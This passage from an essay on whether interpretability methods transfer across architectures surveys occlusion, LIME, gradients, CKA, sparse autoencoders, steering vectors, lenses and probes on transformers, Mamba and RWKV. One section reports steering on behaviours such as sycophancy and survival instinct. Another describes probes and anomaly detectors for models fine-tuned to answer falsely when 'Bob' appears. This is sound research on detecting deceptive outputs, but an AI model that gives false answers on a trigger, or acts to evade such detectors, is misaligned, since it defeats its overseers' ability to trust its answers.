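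The objection is correct that, given the definitions, "if a network supplies X, the method runs on it" cannot be false. But the access explanation also needs the premise that new architectures did supply X, and engineers could have built ones that did not. Diffusion language models, for instance, fill in tokens at many positions at once and refine them over several steps. Barez and colleagues point out that many current methods do not directly apply to these models because those methods measure a model's behaviour by the predicted next token. A method that needs the score for the next token needs only an output, the lowest level of access, but diffusion models do not supply that score in the usual form.

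The definitions also don't ensure that X means the same thing in the new network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each activation to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Activation patching runs on such models, but as Barez and colleagues explain, changing an activation in one layer may change which experts the later layers select. The effect on the output then combines the effects of the patched activation itself and the different routing, which are hard to separate. The network has X and the method produces the usual kind of number, but the usual interpretation of that number is in doubt.

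To answer the charge that the access explanation is irrefutable, we can take a method's requirements from its original description and not revise them after seeing where the method failed. If the original paper lists only gradients and the method later turns out to need rectifiers, that counts against the explanation.

The objection changes what the argument's first premise can claim. If "low-access methods went on working" means only that they still ran, it follows almost automatically from the premise that new architectures kept supplying the same quantities. Showing that their output was still true or useful requires separate evidence for each method and each architecture. A list of methods that someone has run on Mamba therefore gives much less support than it seems to.

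### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

One instructive hard case involves a system that is not a neural network. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods for analysing brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers had already reconstructed the chip's circuit from microscope photographs, including its 3,510 transistors of the main type, and written a simulator accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording could therefore record every transistor at every moment and alter any of them, which is more access than any neuroscientist has to a brain. They also knew what the analysis should find, because how a processor works is taught to computer science students.

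The chip's "behaviours" were three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, each simulated for 10 seconds. Jonas and Kording used a transistor switching from off to on as a stand-in for a neuron's spike.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes a removal experiment, modelled on studies of brain damage, that disabled one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on and checked whether the processor could still draw the first frame of each of three games. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, 200 stopped two games and 186 stopped only one. The other 1,565 had no effect. (These figures add up to 3,511, but the processor has 3,510 transistors, so one figure is presumably off by one.) A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs is part of some simple circuit, such as an adder, that the other two games did not need in order to start.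 The usual reasoning in brain-damage studies would wrongly label it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

The other methods produced similar results.

| Method | Result on the chip | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering transistors by their wiring | Several "types", including ones that store state and ones that control registers | The chip has one physical type of transistor |
| Tuning curves (activity against a property of the stimulus) | A few transistors respond strongly to the brightness of the last pixel drawn | None of the five examples relates directly to brightness |
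| Correlations between transistors | Weak between pairs but strong across large groups, as in brains | The interactions between transistors are very simple |
| Average activity of each region | Rhythms that differ by region, with a brain-like spread of frequencies | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Granger causality (whether one region's past helps predict another's future) | Registers influence the accumulator, but in *Pitfall* the accumulator does not influence the registers | Influence runs both ways |
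| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the clock and the read–write signal | Correct, but of little help in explaining how the chip processes information |

All of these methods ran on the processor and produced output that looked like neuroscience data, but only some of the resulting claims were true. The processor cannot start *Donkey Kong* without certain transistors, and the clock signal exists. The usual interpretation of the tuning curves was wrong.

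The analysis did worst on usefulness. Jonas and Kording wanted the kind of explanation that electrical engineering students get. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and sends data from registers to an arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the methods revealed this hierarchy or even indicated that one existed.

Jonas and Kording give several reasons. Starting a game uses many functions of the chip at once, so removing a part affects a mixture of them. They suggest that removal would have been more meaningful if they had also controlled exactly which code the processor was running. Their method for reducing activity to components allowed only linear relationships, though transistors behave nonlinearly, and it did not account for levels. They also had no hypothesis about what to look for. If they had known that processors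 contain adders, they could have searched for them. Even the correct result about the clock depended on outside knowledge, because they identified the components by comparing them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew.

Jonas and Kording agree that one should be cautious about generalising from a chip to a brain, but they argue that most of the differences should have made the chip easier to analyse, since it is small and deterministic and has only one type of part. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* questions the inference that some transistors are specific to particular games, and points to experiments with carefully designed tasks. In one, neuroscientists recorded thousands of neurons in a zebrafish larva while moving a striped pattern beneath it, which made it swim as if to hold its place in a current. This supports the view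 that the games were poor tasks, and suggests that neuroscientists sometimes have better ones.

The case also leaves open whether the methods worked any worse on the chip than on brains. Jonas and Kording see little reason to think that the methods are more meaningful on brains. If they are right, the methods carried over intact, and the chip exposed an existing weakness because researchers can check the answers there. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends deliberately testing the methods this way on artificial networks, which resemble brains more closely than a processor does and which researchers can observe and manipulate completely.

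Access determined which methods could run, but unlimited access did not bring understanding. The failures came from the tasks, the interpretation and the lack of a theory.

### Explanations of untrained networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a simple test for output that looks right but doesn't depend on the network. They made a saliency map for a trained image classifier, then replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and remade the map after each step. A map that explains what the network has learned should change drastically. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps did. Guided Backpropagation, which follows the gradient backwards but sets negative values to zero at each rectifier, gave nearly the same map for the random network as for the trained one, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The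 maps from Guided Backpropagation and the combined method also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

These results do not correspond to the methods' access requirements. Grad-CAM, which uses a specific component, the last convolutional layer, passed, and so did plain gradients, which require no particular component. Integrated gradients, which meets the formal requirement of implementation invariance, had mixed results. The signs of its values changed almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the bird in the picture was still recognizable. The formula multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's outline remains visible regardless of what the network has learned.

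Whether a particular method passes the test is open to dispute. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on specially constructed tasks where each image contains several objects and only one determines the label. But the principle behind the test applies to any method, and researchers have since extended it well beyond saliency maps. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automatic scores for how understandable a model's features are do not distinguish trained transformers from random ones.

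*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the idea into a statistical test. Its title refers to a 2009 study that found apparent responses to human emotions in the brain scan of a dead fish. The researcher applies a method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and computes

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random versions on which the method scores at least as well as on the trained one. If 7 out of 100 random versions match the trained network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is not below the usual threshold of 0.05.

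The paper applied this test to linear probes trained on BERT to predict the sentiment of film reviews. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. The test gave stronger results for probes trained on a small Pythia model to predict the latitude and longitude of place names. The input embeddings already contained much of this information, but by the final layers, probes on the trained model clearly outperformed probes on versions with random blocks.

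The sentiment probe can read sentiment from a random network's activations because words such as "awful" leave a trace even after passing through random layers. But the network has not learned to represent sentiment. The same could happen with a new architecture. A researcher who trains a probe on Mamba and gets a familiar accuracy has learned little about Mamba until the same kind of probe gets a lower one on a randomised Mamba.

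### Assuming little and learning little

A method that applies to every system may produce results that are not very specific to any of them. Describing an AI system as a function from inputs to outputs, for example, is always possible but rules out almost nothing about how a particular system works. Jonas and Kording's remark about adders suggests that a strong assumption, if correct, tells researchers where to look. Some researchers have built such assumptions into their tools. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) uses the 6502 chip again, this time to train a model to infer which transistors influence which. Removal experiments on one part of the chip provided the correct answers for training, and another part was used for testing. A tool trained this way on one chip would presumably need retraining for a very different system.

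*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states the trade-off more formally. It describes any interpretability task by the questions asked about the network, the explanations the researcher would accept, and the measure of error. As the set of acceptable explanations grows, more of them may fit the answers equally well, so a method that allows every possible explanation may be unable to choose between them.

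This trade-off is only a tendency, because assumptions about a network's wiring are just one way to narrow the set of possible explanations. TREPAN narrowed it by accepting only small decision trees. Thrun's interval analysis could prove rules even though it made weak assumptions about the wiring.

Asking more questions also helps tell networks apart. Deleting one hidden unit, for example, is enough to distinguish A from B. This requires deeper access but assumes only that the network has hidden units. However, large networks often contain several pathways that are each sufficient for the same behaviour, so even a researcher with full access may find two incompatible explanations that both pass the chosen tests.

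## Methods that need only outputs, gradients or activations

Methods with low access requirements nearly always still run on later architectures, so the most important test of the first premise is whether their results on the new network were accurate or useful.

### Occlusion and what it means to remove a word

Occlusion needs only outputs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded how the network's output changed at each position, to test whether the network recognised the object or only its surroundings. In one photograph, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top prediction became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the text on the car, but the classifier's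 output depended most on the wheel.

If f is the network's output, the relevance of part i of an input x is

relevance(i) = f(x) − f(x without i)

This formula does not depend on convolutions or even on neural networks. *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (2021) describes occlusion as a true black-box method and notes that Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko introduced the same technique in 2008.

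The formula requires a definition of "x without i". A grey square is a reasonable stand-in for missing pixels, but text has no equivalent. One can delete the word, replace it with a token for unknown words, or set its embedding to zero. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) treats deletion and zeroing as separate methods. Both have versions that remove several neighbouring words at once. With three-word windows, for example, a word's score is the average effect of removing each window that contains it.

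*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) explains how removing a word to measure its relevance can go wrong. Deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves "This movie great", which is ungrammatical. Replacing the word with a zero vector or padding token keeps the length, but the result may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may behave erratically on it. Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that the full sentence is positive, 90% confident when "is" is deleted, and 70% confident when it is replaced with a zero vector. The relevance of "is" is then 0.05 by deletion and 0.25 by replacement, and the larger figure may mostly measure the model's reaction to a strange input. A common remedy is to average over many replacements drawn from real data.

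Images have the same problem to a lesser degree. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that blacking out pixels pushes predictions towards unrelated classes and interferes with the model's use of the rest of the image. Vision transformers split an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, so researchers can avoid this problem by leaving tokens out. Convolutional networks do not allow this because they expect a complete grid. Changing the architecture improved the method without changing its access requirement.

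Users of generative models must also choose which number to explain. A classifier produces a score for each class, but a language model produces a probability distribution over the next token at every step. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, uses the log probability of a whole reply. For a reply of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, this is ln 0.5 + ln 0.2, or about −2.3. The library also accepts other targets, such as how spread out the model's predictions are.

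Occlusion runs on language models and gives its usual result, a score for each part of the input. Whether the scores are accurate depends on how the researcher chooses to remove each part, which the description "needs only outputs" doesn't cover.

### LIME and additive explanations

Occlusion removes one part at a time. LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, removes many parts in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to treat every model as a black box, partly so that it could explain classifiers that nobody had invented yet. It works as follows:

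1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as words or patches of similar pixels, and mark each part as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Create variants of the input by switching off random parts. Absent patches are greyed out.
3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, to the model's outputs, giving more weight to variants that are close to the original.
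5. Report the weights of the parts.

Formally, for a model f and an input x, LIME chooses the explanation g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z is a variant, z′ is its list of 1s and 0s, π(z) is larger for variants closer to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty on complicated explanations. In the text experiments, Ω simply forbids explanations with more than K words.

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on random forests, support vector machines and Inception, a convolutional image classifier. One support vector machine sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that its predictions relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier would therefore have been unreliable on posts from elsewhere, which its accuracy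 alone did not reveal. This is good evidence that LIME is useful on a model that isn't a neural network.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two limits of the method. Listing which image patches are present cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro". If a model is strongly nonlinear even near the input, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully.

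Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, argue that this second limit applies to transformers in general. An additive model gives each token a weight and sums the weights. If "great" has a weight of 1, the texts "great", "great great" and "great great great" score 1, 2 and 3. In an attention head, the proportions given to the tokens always add up to 1, so averaging identical tokens produces the same vector however many there are. A one-layer transformer therefore gives all three texts the same score. Leemann and colleagues proved that no setting of the weights makes such a transformer match an additive model on every sequence, apart from trivial cases such as a constant output. Their proof omits the word-order information that real transformers receive, but they found the same mismatch experimentally in models that include it.

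Occlusion fails here because removing one of the three copies of "great" does not change the output, so each copy gets a relevance of 0 even though the word is the only evidence.

The proof rules out an exact match over all sequences, but LIME only needs an approximation around one input, so it may still pick out the right words for a transformer. However, a user cannot safely add up its weights to predict the effect of removing several words.

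Leemann and colleagues' replacement, SLALOM, gives every token two numbers, a value and an importance. A text's score is the average of its tokens' values, weighted by importance the way attention weights tokens. If "great" has value 2, "film" has value 0 and both are equally important, then "great film" scores 1, while "great" scores 2 however often it is repeated. Like LIME's weighted sum, SLALOM is a simplified model of the transformer's input–output behaviour, but its form comes from the attention mechanism. SLALOM needs only shallow access to the model, and it explains transformers better because it makes a strong assumption about their structure.

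### Input gradients, from pixels to words

Input-gradient saliency replaces removal with a very small change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, whose score for a class is S(I) = wᵀI + b for an image I. The size of each weight in w indicates how much the corresponding pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a particular image I₀ a linear function approximates it:

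S(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

A colour pixel has three gradients, one per colour channel. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value as the pixel's saliency, so gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give a saliency of 0.7.

Simonyan et al. tested whether their saliency maps pointed at the right place by entering them in the object localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. They had trained the network only on image labels, not object locations. They used each map to estimate the object's outline, then drew a box around it. The error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which used location data, and 50.0% for their own fully supervised entry a year earlier. These results are some evidence that the maps were both accurate and useful for convolutional networks.

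Simonyan and colleagues pointed out that gradients can be computed for units in any layer, not just convolutional ones. Their saliency method runs on a vision transformer with the same formula. Language models are harder because of their input, not their architecture. The gradient has to be taken with respect to each token's embedding, so each token typically gets hundreds of gradient values.

This turns the choice about colour channels into a much bigger one, because the researcher has to reduce hundreds of gradients per word to a single score. One option is the length of the gradient vector, and another is to multiply each gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and add up the products. These can disagree. Suppose two words have embeddings with two entries each:

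| Word | Embedding | Gradient | Length of gradient | Gradient × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hardly" | (1, −2) | (3, 1) | 3.16 | 1 |
| "funny" | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3 |

"Hardly" matters more than twice as much as "funny" when measured by the length of the gradient, but "funny" matters three times as much as "hardly" when measured by the product of the gradient and the embedding, even though both calculations use the same gradients. The gradient also describes a change that no writer could make, because a slightly altered embedding usually doesn't belong to any word.

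Related methods for learning a mask face the same obstacle. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) adapts one from images to text. An image mask can partly dim a pixel, but a token cannot be partly removed, so the adapted method multiplies the embeddings by the mask instead. Transformers that classify a text by averaging over all of its tokens also needed the mask applied a second time, while those that read the answer from one special token did not. The two kinds differ in the last step of the network, which a list of access requirements would not normally mention.

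Gradients transfer to language models in the first two senses, since they run and produce a plausible heat-map over words. There is less evidence that the heat-maps are true. Each gradient is by definition a correct local slope, but ranking words by importance requires a further choice that the network does not determine. Leemann and colleagues class gradients and integrated gradients with the methods that assume a linear model, so their objection to those methods applies to both.

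### Comparing activations without matching units

Activations are hard to compare across networks because unit 5 of one network doesn't correspond to unit 5 of another. Neuroscientists had this problem first, because they wanted to compare brain scans, recordings from single neurons and computer models. Representational similarity analysis, which Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini proposed in 2008, avoids the need to match units. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli and, for each system, makes a table of how different its responses are to every pair of stimuli. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the type of system, so the researcher can correlate them.

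In network A from the earlier example, the hidden unit has activations 2, 4 and 0 for the inputs (3, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 1), so the distances between the three responses are 2, 2 and 4. In network B, the responses to the same inputs are (4, 2), (8, 4) and (0, 0), and the distances are 4.47, 4.47 and 8.94. Every distance in B is 2.24 times the corresponding distance in A, so the two tables of distances correlate perfectly, even though A's layer has one unit and B's has two.

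Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi, Lee and Hinton introduced in 2019, is a descendant of this idea for neural networks. Let X and Y be tables of activations from two networks, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting every column's mean. The linear version is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. In the example, X has the centred entries 0, 2 and −2, and Y has the rows (0, 0), (4, 2) and (−4, −2). Then ‖YᵀX‖² is 16² + 8² = 320, ‖XᵀX‖ is 8 and ‖YᵀY‖ is 40, so CKA is 320 / (8 × 40) = 1.

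Rotating the activations of either network does not change the score. This suits the residual stream, whose individual entries have no special status.

CKA can compare a transformer with Mamba or a convolutional network, as long as both can process the same inputs. Language models must also split text into the same tokens, or the rows of X and Y won't line up. The method is very portable because its inventors deliberately removed any reference to individual units. But a high score only shows that two networks treat the same inputs as similar to each other. Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders*, object that CKA cannot identify the words or concepts behind the similarity.

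### Sparse autoencoders on Pythia and Mamba

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break activations down into more meaningful pieces. Single units often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder learns a long list of directions, called features, and describes each activation vector x as a combination of a few of them:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ), x̂ = Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

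Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active, dᵢ is its direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activity of the features, which keeps most of them at zero. The method reads activations and needs no particular network component. Researchers developed it for language models mainly using transformers.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of 130 million parameters. The two models shared a tokenizer and training data. Mamba has hardly any counterpart to the units in a transformer's feed-forward layers, so they wanted a method that doesn't depend on units. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features after every block of each model and ran both models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all the Mamba features for the one whose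 activity correlated with it best.

Some of the mismatch has nothing to do with architecture, so they repeated the search in easier settings:

| Where they searched for the best match to a Pythia feature | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| A second autoencoder trained on the same Pythia | 0.806 |
| Another Pythia trained from a different random start | 0.725 |
| Mamba | 0.681 |
| A random autoencoder | below about 0.2 |

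Retraining the autoencoder on the same model lowered the correlation between matched features from 1 to 0.806. Using a different training run of Pythia lowered it to 0.725, and switching to Mamba lowered it only slightly more, to 0.681. Individual units matched far worse, with a mean correlation of 0.291 between Pythia and Mamba. Matched features also sat at similar relative depths. For example, features from layer 6 of Pythia's 12 layers tended to match features from around layer 12 of Mamba's 24.

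This is fairly strong evidence that autoencoders find much the same features in both architectures, but the best matches were mostly simple features, such as those for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Features for more abstract themes matched less well. The baseline was a random autoencoder rather than an untrained language model, and two untrained models might also share many of the simple features.

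Nagaraj and colleagues made a similar comparison between a Mamba model of the same size and the smaller Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. They recorded only whether each feature was active on a token, and scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a Pythia feature.

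This figure is much weaker evidence than it seems. "Aligned" means a score above 0.35, and the highest score of any feature was 0.412. Two features that are each active on 70 tokens and share 40 of them score 0.4, because they share 40 of the 100 tokens on which either is active. So even in the best pairs, the tokens on which only one feature is active outnumber those on which both are. Nagaraj and colleagues derived the thresholds from the same data and had no random baseline. Pythia's autoencoder also had 32,768 features to Mamba's 12,288, which made a good match easier to find. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

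They also looked at the few features that matched poorly. One Mamba feature responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and capital letters in foreign words, while its closest match in Pythia responded only to line breaks after times in tables. They suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state makes it combine unrelated formatting details. A smaller autoencoder would also combine features, whatever the model.

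### The most direct test: steering Mamba and RWKV

Paulo and colleagues tested whether three methods that work on transformers also work on recurrent models, which neither comparison of autoencoders shows for Mamba. All three methods need only activations. The researchers paired recurrent models with transformers of similar size, matching Mamba 2.8B (2.8 billion parameters) with BTLM-3B, which had the same pretraining data, and RWKV-v5 7B with Llama-2-7B-chat. Since Llama was already a chat model, they fine-tuned the other three on chat data.

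A steering vector changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. Paulo and colleagues used an existing set of multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, including refusal, hallucination, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and survival instinct. For example, one question asks whether the model consents to being changed so that it uses more slang. Each question appears twice, once with the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the other answer. The steering vector for layer ℓ is

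v(ℓ) = mean of h(ℓ) with the behaviour − mean of h(ℓ) without it

where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at the answer letter. While the model runs, the researcher adds v(ℓ) to the stream after multiplying it by a number, usually between −3 and 3. A positive multiplier should encourage the behaviour and a negative one should discourage it.

Steering worked on both recurrent models, most strongly in the middle layers, but the effects tended to be smaller than in transformers. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and about 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. These figures are for different behaviours, so they compare only the largest effect in each model. Steering hardly affected sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV responded less than Llama on some behaviours, but more consistently, since in Llama a larger multiplier did not always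 have a larger effect. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each multiplier, which probably overstates the effects somewhat in all four models.

They also computed the vector from the recurrent state and added it there, which isn't possible in a transformer. A vector made from the prompts "Use French" and "Write in English" caused RWKV to write a story in French about a dog. Steering the state and the stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the sum of the two. They suggest this is because steering the stream already changes the state. Steering the stream, which also works in transformers, therefore gave most of the benefit, and steering the state added a little.

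Later work on state-space models relies more on their components. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) multiplied selected activations by a constant, which improved the performance of seven models on six benchmarks by an average of 8.27%. The intervention only changes activations, but they selected those that varied most with Δ, the parameter that controls how strongly a new token updates Mamba's state. Transformers have no Δ, so applying the method to them would require a different way to select activations.

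In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) transferred a steering vector, the direction that makes one model refuse requests, to another model through a linear map between their residual streams. When they fitted the map on ordinary questions, the transferred direction had 54% of the effect of the target model's own refusal direction. Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the fitting data raised this to 102%. All eleven models were transformers, so the experiment shows transfer within one architecture but leaves open whether a direction would transfer to Mamba.

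### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, shows what a language model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. Because each block adds to the residual stream, the final scores for the next token are

f(h(ℓ)) = LayerNorm[h(ℓ) + everything later blocks add] W_U

where LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The logit lens sets the later additions to zero:

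LogitLens(h(ℓ)) = LayerNorm[h(ℓ)] W_U

Early layers may use different directions from the last layer to represent the same thing. The tuned lens, from Belrose and others in 2023, therefore trains a matrix A(ℓ) and an offset b(ℓ) for each layer, so that the prediction comes as close as possible to the model's final one:

TunedLens(h(ℓ)) = LogitLens(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and one RWKV model. As in transformers, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth.

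Mamba differed in the early layers, where both lenses mostly returned the token the model had just read, and the logit lens predicted the next token much worse than in RWKV. Because these Mamba models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a token's vector that has barely changed since the embedding decodes to the token itself. A transformer with a shared matrix should show the same effect, so this is a difference between particular models rather than between recurrence and attention.

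According to Paulo and colleagues, the lens conceptually depends on only one feature of the transformer, pre-norm residual blocks, which modern recurrent models also have. A pre-norm block rescales its input before computing the result that it adds to the stream. The idea behind the lens is older, as Alain and Bengio used linear probes in 2016 to read predictions from the middle layers of ResNets, which are convolutional networks with residual connections. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024), the longer version of the study, adds that it is unclear whether the lens makes sense for the original 2017 transformer, which rescaled after the addition. The lens may therefore suit Mamba better than it suits some transformers.

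A residual stream may not be enough for the logit lens either. DiffusionGemma is a diffusion language model with a mostly standard transformer architecture, but *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports difficulty getting the lens to work well on intermediate layers between the steps in which the model refines its text. The cause is unknown, but the lens may also rely on the stream being a gradually improving guess at the next token, which is not how a diffusion model uses it.

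Even on ordinary transformers, researchers disagree about what the logit lens reveals. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested steering vectors, which are meant to make a model perform a given task such as a word transformation, on 12 tasks and six models. Steering often succeeded when the logit lens could not decode the right answer at any layer, but the lens decoded the answer when steering failed in only 3 of 72 cases. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that the logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. The two results are compatible if decoding the answer with the lens is good evidence that steering will work, while failing to decode it is only weak evidence that steering will fail. A failure to decode the answer on a new architecture would then be even weaker evidence.

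### Probes on models trained to give false answers

In their last experiment, Paulo and colleagues tested whether probes can recover a correct answer when the model gives a wrong one. They used a design that Mallen and Belrose had created for transformers. They fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba 2.8B and eleven of BTLM, each on a different yes-or-no task, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and wrongly when it contained "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where a probe that had only learned to copy the model's output would fail.

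They also built an anomaly detector to notice when the model was in its "Bob" mode. It collects the probe's outputs from all layers into a vector x and measures its distance from the easy Alice examples, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

A large distance suggests something unusual is happening inside the model. Each score below is the probability that a probe or detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

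| Method used to train the probe | Probe, Mamba | Probe, BTLM | Detector, Mamba | Detector, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on pairs of opposite answers | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
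| Contrastive representation clustering (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The probes did slightly better on Mamba, and the detectors slightly worse. (In the longer version's results for each task, the detector's scores for linear discriminant analysis on Mamba average 0.79, not 0.82.) Those results also show that the probes did poorly on the same tasks in both architectures. Averaged over the methods, they scored 0.92 on sentiment but about 0.5 on modular addition and squaring. On modular addition, the models scored only 0.59 on Alice's hard questions, so there may have been little knowledge for a probe to find.

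This is the study's best evidence that a method both runs on Mamba and gives true results, because the probes were correct on cases where the model's own answers were wrong. It is weaker evidence of usefulness, since people do not need a probe to detect falsehoods they introduced themselves. The study also did not compare against randomised copies of Mamba, so it does not establish how much of the probes' accuracy came from what the model had learned.

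Paulo and colleagues named as a major gap in their study that they had not tested circuit methods, which trace a behaviour to particular parts of a network. Wang and colleagues tested such methods on one behaviour in Mamba. When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, language models tend to predict "B". Transformers do this mainly with two attention heads. Wang and colleagues replaced activations along chosen routes through Mamba and found an analogous mechanism in the small convolution and the recurrent state of layer 17. It stores the information one token later than they expected, and they don't know why. The general procedure could be applied to Mamba, but they had to choose new places to intervene because Mamba lacks the attention heads that transformers use.

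Barez and colleagues write that by November 2026 researchers had adapted steering vectors, tuned lenses, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to models such as Mamba and RWKV, "with varying success".

### How far the first premise holds

The record supports the first premise well if "went on working" means that a method still ran and gave its usual kind of output. The exceptions involve models with new kinds of output, such as diffusion models. The evidence that the methods' results stayed true is uneven. For steering, the tuned lens and probes, there is direct evidence from recurrent models studied alongside transformers of similar size. For occlusion, LIME and input gradients, the clearest successes are on images or older text classifiers, and there are specific reasons to distrust their scores on language models. There is little evidence that any of these methods is useful on a new architecture.

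Methods that change or remove parts of the input assumed that a part could be dimmed slightly or blanked out and the input would still make sense. These two assumptions account for most of the difficulties. They hold for pixels, within limits, but not for words. Moving from images to text therefore caused more trouble than moving between architectures. Low access requirements did not prevent this, because they don't cover what a method assumes about the input.

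The lenses assume a residual stream. A plain LSTM has activations at every layer that a probe or CKA can read, but its layers do not add to a running sum that an unembedding matrix could decode partway through. Steering can in principle be applied to any vector, but Paulo and colleagues applied it to the residual stream, which their probes also read. Their results therefore fit the access explanation and the view that the methods carried over because Mamba and RWKV kept the transformer's residual stream equally well.

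## Methods tied to filters, gates and attention heads

The second premise of the access explanation is that methods needing a particular component stopped working on architectures without it, unless someone re-derived them. Methods built around pooling layers, gates and attention heads did have this problem. Researchers found several ways around it, and in a few cases a later architecture included the component again.

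### Running a convolutional network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in a paper that was mainly about another method, the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet. It shows which pattern in an image caused a given activation deep inside a convolutional network. The researcher runs the image through the network, sets every activation in the chosen layer to zero except one, and works back towards the pixels. Each layer takes three operations:

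1. Unpool. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small patch, so nothing can fully undo it. During the forward pass the researcher therefore records where each largest value was. These positions are known as switches. The value goes back to its switch and zeros fill the rest of the patch.
2. Rectify. Negative values become zero, as they do in the forward pass.
3. Filter. The network's own filters run over the result, flipped vertically and horizontally.

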